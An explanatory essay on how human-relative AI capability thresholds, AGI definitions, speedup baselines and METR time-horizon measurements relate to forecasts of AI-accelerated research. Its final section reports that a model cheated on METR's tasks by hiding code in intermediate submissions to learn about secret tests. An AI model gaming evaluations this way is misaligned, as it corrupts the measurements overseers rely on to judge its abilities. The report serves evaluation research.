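# Human-relative AI capability thresholds and the research time they would save

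## The question and the concepts it needs

People who forecast AI development often describe a future system by comparing it with human workers. For example, it might program as well as the best engineer at a leading company, or outperform 90% of the professionals in some occupation. Such a description is a human-relative threshold, which is a capability level defined by the performance of a stated group of people, called the reference population. AI companies also write these thresholds into their safety policies.

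Much of the interest in human-relative capability thresholds comes from the possibility that an AI system good at AI research could help build better AI systems, since this research is mostly work that people do at computers. A forecaster who takes this possibility seriously has to ask how much sooner research results would arrive if an AI system matched a skilled researcher.

Forecasters who assume that AI systems will outperform human researchers do not necessarily expect AI progress to become much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study, with answers from August 2025, on the probability that AI developers would soon make as much progress in two years as they made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median AI forecasting expert answered 20%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with proven skill at prediction, answered 8%. For scenarios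 in which AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, the probability was still only 18%. This is presumably the superforecasters' answer, since the experts gave a higher one even without that assumption.

A thought experiment supports the opposite view. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (R&D is research and development), the forecasters Greenblatt and Lifland ask the reader to picture an AI company with as much computing power as today's companies but fewer researchers and less working time. They argue that a reader who expects this company to make much less progress should expect much more from a company with many fast automated researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes a similar comparison: AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or they worked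 a tenth as fast. This is a good reason to think that researchers' labour matters now, but a weaker reason to think that ten times more labour would help as much as ten times less would hurt. With ten times as many researchers, a company may be limited by something other than labour.

### Four steps from skill to progress

Getting from a human-relative threshold to a speed takes four quantities, each of which feeds the next:

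1. the capability level, or how well the system performs relative to the reference population;
2. the work it can do, or which tasks in an actual laboratory it completes to a usable standard;
3. the labour saved, or how many hours of researchers' time this frees or adds;
4. the change in the pace of progress, or how much sooner the results arrive.

A forecast can be right about any of these and wrong about the next.

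Forecasters often express the capability level as a percentile. A programmer at the 90th percentile of a group performs better than 90% of that group. The percentile depends on the group, so a programmer at the 90th percentile of everyone who codes for a living might be near the middle of the staff at a leading AI company. To find an AI system's percentile, evaluators test it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also need a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions.

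Those conditions can decide the result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) summarises what AI companies report about recent models on benchmarks of AI research. On optimisation problems, the models generally beat people who are given between 8 and 40 hours, but people given longer might win. The same models have low pass rates on complex debugging problems, so a good result on one kind of research task is poor evidence about another.

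**Capability without usable work.** A benchmark may cover too little of the job. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. It points out that current benchmarks deal mainly with software engineering and not with, for instance, choosing which idea to pursue. That choice is part of research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results, as distinct from running the experiments. Researchers also have to manage ambiguous goals, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, whereas a benchmark has a set goal and scoring rule.

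AI performance varies even within the hands-on part of AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents (AI systems that write and run code over many steps) succeeded on their own 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them and 25% when writing the code that runs finished models. A single percentile for "AI research" would hide these differences.

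AI can save labour by automation, where it does work without people, or by assistance, where it makes people faster at their work. (Chan and colleagues use "automation" for the whole range, from an AI that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out every stage.) When AI automates a task, the laboratory saves the time a person would have spent on it, and with enough computing power it can run many copies of the system at once. When AI assists, someone still has to set the task, read the output and repair it. That time must be subtracted from the time saved, so AI can produce usable work without saving labour.

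At present both happen. OpenAI estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. That is fast growth, but people still have something to do on more than half of those tasks. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic users of ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to get clarification, a check or a revision.

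The saving can even be negative. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with open-source software developers in early 2025. The developers thought AI had sped them up by about 20%, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes this partly to inexperience with the tools, which have improved a great deal since. The trial remains a useful warning because the developers were using AI on real work and still misjudged whether it saved them time.

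A laboratory may also leave a capable system unused. Cunningham and colleagues call research automatable when AI can, on its own and at equal cost, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers. They add that automatable research may not be automated, since people might keep doing the work because adoption is slow or regulation requires it.

**Saved labour without faster progress.** Labour is one of several inputs to AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model better algorithms as the product of human researchers, AI systems (with the computing power that runs them), experimental compute, and existing algorithms. Experimental compute is the computing power a laboratory uses to run research experiments.

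Existing algorithms belong on the list because new ones start from them. The stock of algorithms has grown quickly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A larger stock could make the next improvement easier to find, or harder if researchers have already found the easy ones. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady improvement has required an ever-growing research effort.

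A laboratory can therefore gain labour and still be held up by a long training run, or by the people who do whatever the AI cannot. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists both among the things that could slow an acceleration. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in science more widely in *AI in Science*, a survey of over 600 scientists. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research, but they also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output. These are the scientists' own estimates, but the problem is plausible, because saving an hour on writing does not speed up the experiment needed to test a hypothesis.

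How large the gap between labour and progress might be is a matter of guesswork so far. One guess, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, is that researchers working four times faster would make AI progress go 1.75 times faster. (Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, and Mythos is a model from the AI company Anthropic.)

### Compared with what

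A speedup is a ratio, but people who quote one often leave out the baseline. "Twice as fast" is only meaningful relative to a stated baseline, such as no AI or the AI tools of a particular year.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), for example, reports a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. People working with Fable 5 took roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached after eight, which gives the reported speedup of 1.8 (8 ÷ 4.4).

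That figure compares one AI model with another, so it doesn't measure how fast anyone would have been without AI. Suppose that Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI (an invented number), and that the two gains multiply. Fable 5 would then make people 1.8 times as fast as they were with Opus 4.6, and 2.7 times as fast as they would be without AI.

One document can also contain very different numbers because they come from different comparisons, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at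 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The 12 and the 1.9 measure different things against different baselines. The 12 compares individuals' work with AI to their work without it, while the 1.9 compares the improvement in the company's models to their improvement in an earlier period. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, dates that period from March 2024 to October 2025. AI coding tools already existed then, so the 1.9 does not compare progress with AI to progress without it.

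Both numbers are uncertain. Infobae reports that METR regards the staff estimates as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and a gain for individuals is not the same as an acceleration of the whole company. METR also allows that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Outsiders cannot resolve these doubts because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

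Researchers find it increasingly hard to observe people working with no AI at all, which looks like the natural standard for comparison. Kwa mentions that METR could not run a randomised trial of more recent tools because developers were too attached to using AI. Soon there may be few people whose unaided speed researchers can measure in their normal work.

An alternative is to fix the baseline at a given year, for example by comparing with researchers who have only the AI tools that were public in January 2023. The threshold then stays the same as tools improve, whereas "three times faster than with last year's tools" describes a different system every year. A fixed year also avoids another problem: if the top experts of 2030 hand most of their work to an AI system, comparing the system with them amounts to comparing it with itself. However, nobody works with the 2023 tools any more, so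 the denominator of the ratio has to be estimated.

For some purposes, a recent model is still the better baseline. A company deciding whether its newest model needs new precautions may care mostly about what changed since the last one. Problems arise when someone compares the company's answer with a figure that uses a different baseline.

### A laboratory of 100 researchers

A hypothetical laboratory illustrates these distinctions. Its 100 researchers spend half their working time on code and half on other work, such as reading, discussing, planning experiments and interpreting results. The laboratory then gets an AI system that lets them write code eight times faster than they did with no AI, but doesn't help with their other work. The staff and computers stay the same. What is the laboratory's speedup?

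Both numbers have a loose basis in fact. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. To work out what this implies for research, Kwa assumed that researchers spent half their time on code before AI. He says this was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and that he is substantially uncertain about it.

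Anthropic's eight is a quantity of code, whereas the invented laboratory's eight is the speed of writing it. The two match only if researchers keep spending the same amount of time on code. They might well spend less, because they finish the code sooner and have other work to do, or more, because code has become such an easy way to get results.

"Speedup" could mean at least four things in this laboratory:

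- The task speedup is how many times faster the researchers do a given task with AI than without it. For writing code it is eight, by assumption.
- The researcher uplift is the factor at which the AI's help is worth as much as having each researcher work that many times faster, at everything and not just at code.
- The parallel uplift is the factor at which the help is worth as much as having that many times more researchers. Would the laboratory sooner have the AI system, or another 100 people at their usual speed?
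- The progress multiplier is how many times faster the field advances with the AI's help than it would without it.

The description specifies only the task speedup. Kwa writes of the Anthropic figure that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. The researcher uplift depends on how the 100 people use the hours they save, and on whether more code helps them when their reading and planning are no faster. Some of the new code may be worth little. For instance, Kwa's colleagues at METR now generate code they would never have bothered to write by hand, including a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. The progress multiplier also depends on whether the laboratory's computers, which are no faster than before, can run the experiments the code is for.

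## Choosing the reference level: whose skill, which percentile, which tasks

The laboratory's eightfold speedup was an assumption. Forecasters more often begin a step earlier, with a system that matches some group of people, and what they can conclude from the match depends on five settings:

1. the reference population, or the people with whom they compare the system;
2. the level within that population, such as the median, the 90th percentile or the best person in it;
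3. the breadth of tasks on which the system has to reach that level;
4. the cost and speed at which it has to do so;
5. the tools and time that the people get.

A threshold can describe very different systems if it doesn't specify whose skill, which percentile, or which tasks it uses. Most attempts to specify these come from people trying to define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the full range of human mental abilities.

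### Five definitions side by side

The best-known scale is Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023), which ranks systems against adults who have the skill in question. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an Expert system the 90th and an Exceptional system the 99th. Emerging AI, the level below these, is about as good as an unskilled person, and Superhuman AI, the level above them, outperforms everyone. A system that reaches the Competent level on most cognitive tasks is a Competent AGI.

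Two later proposals compare AI with educated people in general. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches a well-educated adult on ten cognitive abilities, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, taken from a widely used psychological theory of intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) uses a different list of ten. It proposes giving the same tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then reporting each system's percentile on each ability.

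Forecasters need a definition that someone can later judge as met or unmet. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* sets a higher threshold with "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TEDAI), which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all work a person could do remotely.

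| Definition | Reference population | Level | Breadth | Cost and speed | Tools and time for the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Adults who have the relevant skill | 50th, 90th or 99th percentile | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | No limits | Left open |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adults | Match such an adult; no percentile | Ten cognitive abilities | No cost limit; speed at simple tasks is one of the ten abilities | As in the human tests they adapt |
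| Burnell and colleagues | Representative adults with at least upper secondary education | Percentile reported, no pass mark | Ten cognitive faculties | No cost limit; speed measured separately | Same tools and instructions as the AI system |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Professionals in each occupation | 90th percentile | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At most 5 times the cost of equivalent human labour | Performance as of 2025 |
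| Greenblatt's TEDAI | Top human experts | Better than all of them | Virtually all tasks doable by remote work | At least twice as fast, at most 5 times the cost | Only AI that was available by January 2023 |

### What the settings change

**Population and level.** The same percentile represents much more skill among professionals than among all adults. Suppose 5% of adults work in an occupation, and they are the 5% who are best at it. The median professional is then at the 97.5th percentile of adults, and the 90th-percentile professional is at the 99.5th. An AI system at the 99th percentile of adults would beat only 80% of the professionals. People don't sort into jobs this neatly, so the real gap is smaller, but in the same direction.

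The best profile Burnell and colleagues describe is a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties, which could match almost anyone in their sample. But a representative sample of a few thousand adults would contain hardly any AI researchers, which limits what the tests could reveal about research.

"Adults who have the relevant skill" is a narrower group but still loosely defined. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would include every adult who is literate and fluent in English, which covers both novelists and people who write the occasional email. They also seem to break their own rule by rating DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Most people can't draw well, so the comparison should have been with people who can. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions,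 concludes that the DeepMind levels need to be specified further before anyone can map percentiles to them.

**Breadth.** "Most cognitive tasks" could mean 51% or 99% of them. Morris and colleagues think the share should be very high but probably not 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and we still call people generally intelligent. They decline to give a number. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that Morris and colleagues recognise only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general, whereas a later proposal by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel considers how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are.

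A definition can also list abilities instead of tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately list ten abilities, and they describe the result as human-level AI as opposed to "economy-level" AI. A well-educated adult with no training in the field can't debug a language model, so a system could match that adult on all ten abilities and be of no immediate use to an AI laboratory. Like the adult, however, the system might be able to learn the work.

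Morris and colleagues define AGI by what a system could do, whether or not anyone deploys it, and they set no limit on cost. This is a problem because, as a reader of Greenblatt's post pointed out, some systems may complete a task only with an absurd amount of computing power. Such a system could be at the Expert level and save no labour, because hiring an expert would be cheaper.

Setting a cost limit is hard because AI affects prices. Greenblatt originally required TEDAI to be at least twice as cheap as human labour. Suppose a system does for $50 what a person does for $100. Employers switch to the system, so wages fall and computing power becomes more expensive, until both cost perhaps $75. The system is as capable as before but no longer meets the requirement. Greenblatt therefore loosened the limit to five times the human cost. He also suggested a more thorough fix, using the wages and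 computing prices one would have expected without AI's effect on them.

Speed needs its own limit because a slow system may be cheap and still delay a project. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a coding bug that one system fixes in a minute and another in six hours. The two systems would score the same on a test that records only whether the bug is fixed.

**Tools and time.** Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people compared with the AI may use tools, and suggest that the answer depends on what the AI would replace. To judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, they would compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology. By the same logic, a laboratory deciding whether to replace its researchers should compare the AI system with researchers who use the best tools they have. Greenblatt limits his experts to AI from before February 2023 so that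 the threshold doesn't move as tools improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's professionals perform as they did in 2025, with whatever AI they used that year, so their tools make them a slightly stronger group than Greenblatt's experts.

Time can matter just as much. On the optimisation problems described earlier, people given more than 40 hours might still beat the AI models. The definitions based on jobs avoid choosing a time limit by comparing the system with people's ordinary work, but then nobody can check the result with a short test.

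### How far the definition moves the date

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters in April and May 2026 using its definition of AGI. The median expert gave an 80% probability that most members of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert expected this agreement in 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

The 2050 median is conditional on the panel agreeing this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not. A forecaster with exactly these numbers would give AGI a 40% probability by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so the date by which they consider AGI as likely as not would fall between 2050 and 2065.

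The same survey also asked when an AI system will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, which allows a fairly clean comparison with the AGI threshold. The median expert answered 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028, compared with 2050 and 2047 for AGI. The dates therefore differed by about twenty years between thresholds, but only by two or three between groups of forecasters.

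Those two thresholds are far apart, since one covers only software and the other every desk job. The medians also hide disagreement within each group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed earlier forecasts from the same panel and found that roughly half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. So people who accept the same definition still give very different dates.

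Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has two AGI questions whose definitions are closer together. "Weakly general AI" requires a single system to meet a list of criteria, and the resolution rules accept a credible statement by its developers that it can. "General AI" has a more demanding definition that includes robotics. The site's question list shows medians of September 2027 for weakly general AI and November 2030 for general AI, so the stronger definition adds a little over three years. The uncertainty range for the earlier date is about as wide, from September 2026 to November 2029.

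Metaculus users thus expect general AI almost twenty years before the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI. Differences in definition affect this gap, but it is hard to tell by how much, or even in which direction. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, calls the Metaculus definition too strict because it requires robotics, which an AI system doesn't need for remote work or for much scientific research. The review also calls the definition too lax because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific insights, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

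The forecasters differ too. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. When 33 superforecasters used the same definition in 2022, their median was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. The definition can't explain why they expected AGI later, but the date of the survey may matter as much as who took part, because they answered before ChatGPT led many forecasters to expect AGI sooner. Asking the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to use the Metaculus definition today would better test how much the choice of forecasters matters.

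*Futures of Intelligence* (2026) attributes the spread of public AGI forecasts almost entirely to people confusing different capability levels. This is too strong, given how much experts disagree even when they use the same definition. Two wordings may also produce different forecasts without describing different levels. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The 69-year gap therefore looks like an effect of the wording rather than of a higher threshold.

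Careful organisations also word the threshold imprecisely. A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's report describes AGI as outperforming "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in an occupation sets a much higher standard than someone at the 90th percentile.

### When ability is uneven

No AI system is equally good at everything, so a definition needs a rule for combining results on different tasks. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight kinds of ability for several AI systems. The systems tended to be strongest at language, factual memory and social understanding. They were weakest at planning, working out how to achieve a goal, and keeping track of objects that are out of sight. This order was much the same for the best systems as for the others, which suggests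 that a better model may improve overall but still be weakest at the same things.

Suppose a research job consists of ten tasks. An AI system is at the 99th percentile of professionals on nine of them and at the 9th percentile on the tenth, which is noticing that an experiment has gone wrong. Does the system meet a 90th-percentile threshold?

- If the rule is to average the percentiles, it does: (9 × 99 + 9) ÷ 10 = 90.
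- If the rule is to reach the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, it does, though only just.
- If the rule is to reach the 90th percentile on every task, it fails badly.

An employer would prefer the strictest rule here, because a system that can't tell when an experiment has gone wrong will produce a lot of worthless results, and someone has to check all of them. Counting tasks also doesn't account for how long each one takes, and the failed task might take up half the working week even though it is only a tenth of the list.

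"At the 90th percentile on average" has a second ambiguity, because people's skills are uneven too. If the ten skills were unrelated, an average percentile of about 62 would be enough to rank above 90% of people, since hardly anyone is excellent at everything. Skills tend to go together, so the actual figure would be higher, but still below 90. The AI system in the example, with an average of 90, might outrank nearly every professional on a combined score and still be unable to do the job alone.

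Combined scores for actual systems have the same problem. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57% in total and 0 for long-term memory storage, the ability to learn new things and retain them. A system with full marks on everything else could score 90% and forget each day's work by the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI, but a reader who saw only the 90% might think this system nearly qualified.

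Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties. They expect that a system below the human median on any of them would struggle with at least some real-world tasks. A system that cannot plan, for instance, would probably do badly on long projects. They add that researchers still have to show how weaknesses on the tests affect actual work, so for now the percentiles are more useful for suggesting where a system might fail than for predicting how much work it can do.

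Some AI researchers go further and argue that uneven ability makes it pointless to ask when AGI will arrive, because AI ability has many dimensions and nobody agrees on how to combine them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) replies that a definition requiring expert performance on *all* tasks is still coherent, and that an uneven system just hasn't met it yet.

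That is right, but the definition then depends entirely on the system's worst task. A commenter on Greenblatt's post about TEDAI pointed out that once an AI system is competitive with top experts at its worst task, it will be far better than them at most others. The commenter expected such a system to seem much smarter than a top expert in more than half of all fields, whereas Greenblatt had described it as roughly as smart as one. If the commenter is right, AI could transform research well before anyone can say that a system meets the definition.

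### Knowledge that people pick up on the job

A related difficulty with Greenblatt's definition is that many jobs depend on detailed experience that nobody has written down. The same commenter gave the example of engineers in the AI chip supply chain who know how their own operation works. An AI system might be able to take over such a job after a month of learning from the engineer, but not on the first day.

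Taken literally, the definition of TEDAI requires an AI to outperform that engineer without the month of learning. There are many such jobs, and most are too minor for anyone to have trained an AI to do them, so AI might not meet the literal threshold until long after it has overtaken people at everything important.

The commenter suggested borrowing an idea from Tom Davidson, who has modelled how quickly advanced AI might develop. In Davidson's model, as the commenter remembered it, a task is "readily" automatable if organisations could profitably make the necessary adjustments within a year. The commenter thought a year was too long when important milestones may be only months apart. The commenter also doubted the profitability condition, because AI labour might be so valuable elsewhere that it made sense to leave some people in their old jobs.

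Greenblatt agreed that his definition had left this open. He said he now uses TEDAI to mean a system that an employer would strictly prefer to any human expert in important fields, setting aside narrow job-specific experience.

The change brings the threshold closer to what he wanted it to mark, but makes it harder to apply. For example, it is unclear whether knowing the history of a laboratory's failed experiments is narrow experience or part of being a good researcher there. A time limit such as "after a month on the job" would be easier to check, and people also need time to settle in. It would also test whether the system can learn from experience, which excluding that experience does not. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which shows that this ability can lag behind the rest, though a company could also train a model further on the company's records.

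### Is human level the wrong threshold?

Some critics would drop the comparison with people altogether. They see "human level" as a proxy for the abilities that matter, and think the proxy gets worse as AI approaches that level. For example, a forecaster interested in research wants to know when AI will speed up research, which could happen before or after AI matches people.

It could happen before then because AI need not work the way people do. Chess programs overtook grandmasters by examining far more moves, probably without matching their feel for a position. Go programs that could beat top professionals had a weakness that amateurs could exploit. In research, an AI system with poor judgement about which idea to pursue might compensate by testing a hundred ideas. This works only where each test uses few resources, so it is less promising for experiments that take up much of a laboratory's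 computing power.

Greenblatt also guesses that AI will speed up research before it reaches human level. He supposes that an AI system could help an AI company as much as making its staff three times faster would, while seeming, overall, about as smart as a new junior engineer in the bottom quarter of Google's hires. Its speed, persistence and wide knowledge would make up for this. He has no measurements to support this, but such a system could plausibly be very useful while meeting none of the definitions in the table.

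AI could also match people and change little. A system exactly as good, fast and expensive as one researcher would contribute as much as one more researcher. Any dramatic effect would come from advantages over people, such as speed or the ability to run many copies, which a percentile doesn't measure.

Critics have proposed several replacements. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues for watching when AI becomes better than people at strategy, which it considers far more important than the usual thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tracking several abilities instead of one threshold. Greenblatt himself prefers to describe systems by how much they speed up AI research labour. He later wished he had included a level for the full automation of AI research, which he thinks probably comes before TEDAI. TEDAI has to make up every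 deficit relative to people, including in vision, and AI research may not require all of that.

One practical reason to keep the term "human level" is that people outside the field understand it quickly. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"* argues against the term, but a reply to it defends using the term in hypothetical discussions, for systems whose broad abilities are neither clearly below nor clearly above people's. The reply concedes that such a system may never exist, because AI could remain clearly worse than people at some things until it is far better at most others.

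A better reason to keep the human comparison is that nobody has a complete list of the abilities research requires, so a threshold built from such a list might miss one. Human researchers have all of these abilities, because they do the research. A system that matched them at every part of their job, at similar cost and speed, could replace them even if nobody could explain why they were good at it.

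This argument supports comparing a system with the people who do the work in question, but not with people in every other occupation. For AI research, the reference population would be the researchers at a leading laboratory, and the tasks would include everything their jobs involve. A system could then meet the threshold without being able to practise law, but it would have to be able to notice that an experiment had gone wrong.

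## Thresholds stated in working time, money or workers removed

A threshold that requires AI to match a laboratory's researchers at every part of their job is hard to test, so some forecasters and evaluators have looked for a single quantity to use instead. They express AI ability as an amount of human working time, as a budget, or as the progress a laboratory would lose if its people left.

### Time as a measure of difficulty

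*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) calls a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each task. Ngo sets no time limit for the AI. A 1-second AGI would have to recognise objects and judge whether sentences are grammatical. A 1-hour AGI would have to write short articles and diagnose patients, and a 1-month AGI would have to make scientific discoveries. A 1-year AGI would have to beat experts at basically everything, because Ngo thinks people can almost always split longer projects into shorter ones.

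This still relies on a percentile, since beating most experts means outperforming the median one. But Ngo doubts that the exact percentile matters much, so the threshold depends mainly on the time limit. He also extends the idea to teams, defining a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t. He typically thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

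Ngo has several reasons to expect AI to master short tasks before long ones. Even people find it hard to stay coherent over a long project. Longer tasks also take a language model further from its training data, and developers can gather less data on tasks that take weeks. In 2023 he thought existing systems were 1-second AGIs, nearly 1-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from 1-hour AGIs.

Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. A commenter on Ngo's post compared summarising a 10,000-page book with a month of research on a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The commenter had done such research, and had spent the time building concepts that existed nowhere else. They expected AI to manage the summary soon, but thought the lidar research would always be beyond language models. Ngo replied that AI won't become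 able to do all month-long tasks at once, but will do so over a shorter period than people would expect without his framework. If the commenter is right, t varies so much between kinds of task that a single value is a poor description of a system.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon turns a similar idea into a measurement. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, credit Ngo with proposing the comparison and calculate the number in four steps:

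1. They time people. Professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times becomes a task's length.
2. They have an AI system attempt each task about eight times, and count each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. They fit a curve that gives the system's chance of success at any task length.
4. They read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, which is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

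The original 170 tasks varied widely. One of the easiest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

The curve has the form p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half for any β.

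Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of about five minutes. The five-minute figure is an extrapolation, since METR would need many more tasks to measure a 99% horizon. If it is roughly right, a system could complete some projects that take people days and still be unreliable at much shorter work.

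Kwa and colleagues timed people on over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and for 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate the length. Leaving out failed attempts probably makes the tasks look shorter than they are, because people who would have needed the longest are more likely to give up. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks its results, warns that the times probably overstate how long an expert needs, because the participants knew much less about each task than someone doing similar work in their own job.

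How long a task takes can depend heavily on whether the person already knows the project. In a small experiment on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as its maintainers did. The AI systems' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to roughly one to three hours of work by someone who already knew the project.

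A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI system can work unattended. AI agents typically complete a task several times faster than people do. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

METR (2026) expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. It points out that if a system's horizon were the same for every kind of task, evaluators could predict how well the system would do at a new task without testing it. Even within METR's tests, a task's length is an imperfect guide to whether a system will succeed. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

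Doublings of the horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty, which matters for forecasts that extend the trend by counting doublings. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

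### The readings of 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. It also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

METR can measure a system's time horizon only with tasks long enough that the system often fails them. The longest task in the 2025 paper takes a person about 30 hours, and few long tasks have measured human times. Timing a task of that length means paying a skilled person for most of a working week, and the attempt yields no usable time if that person fails.

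METR had more trouble with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. For instance, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

- Counting every cheating attempt as a failure, which is METR's standard method, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
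- Discarding those attempts gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

The top of the second interval is over five years of full-time work because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The standard method, which counts cheating as failure, could be too harsh because a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, but counting cheating as success is clearly too generous. METR regards none of the three figures as robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

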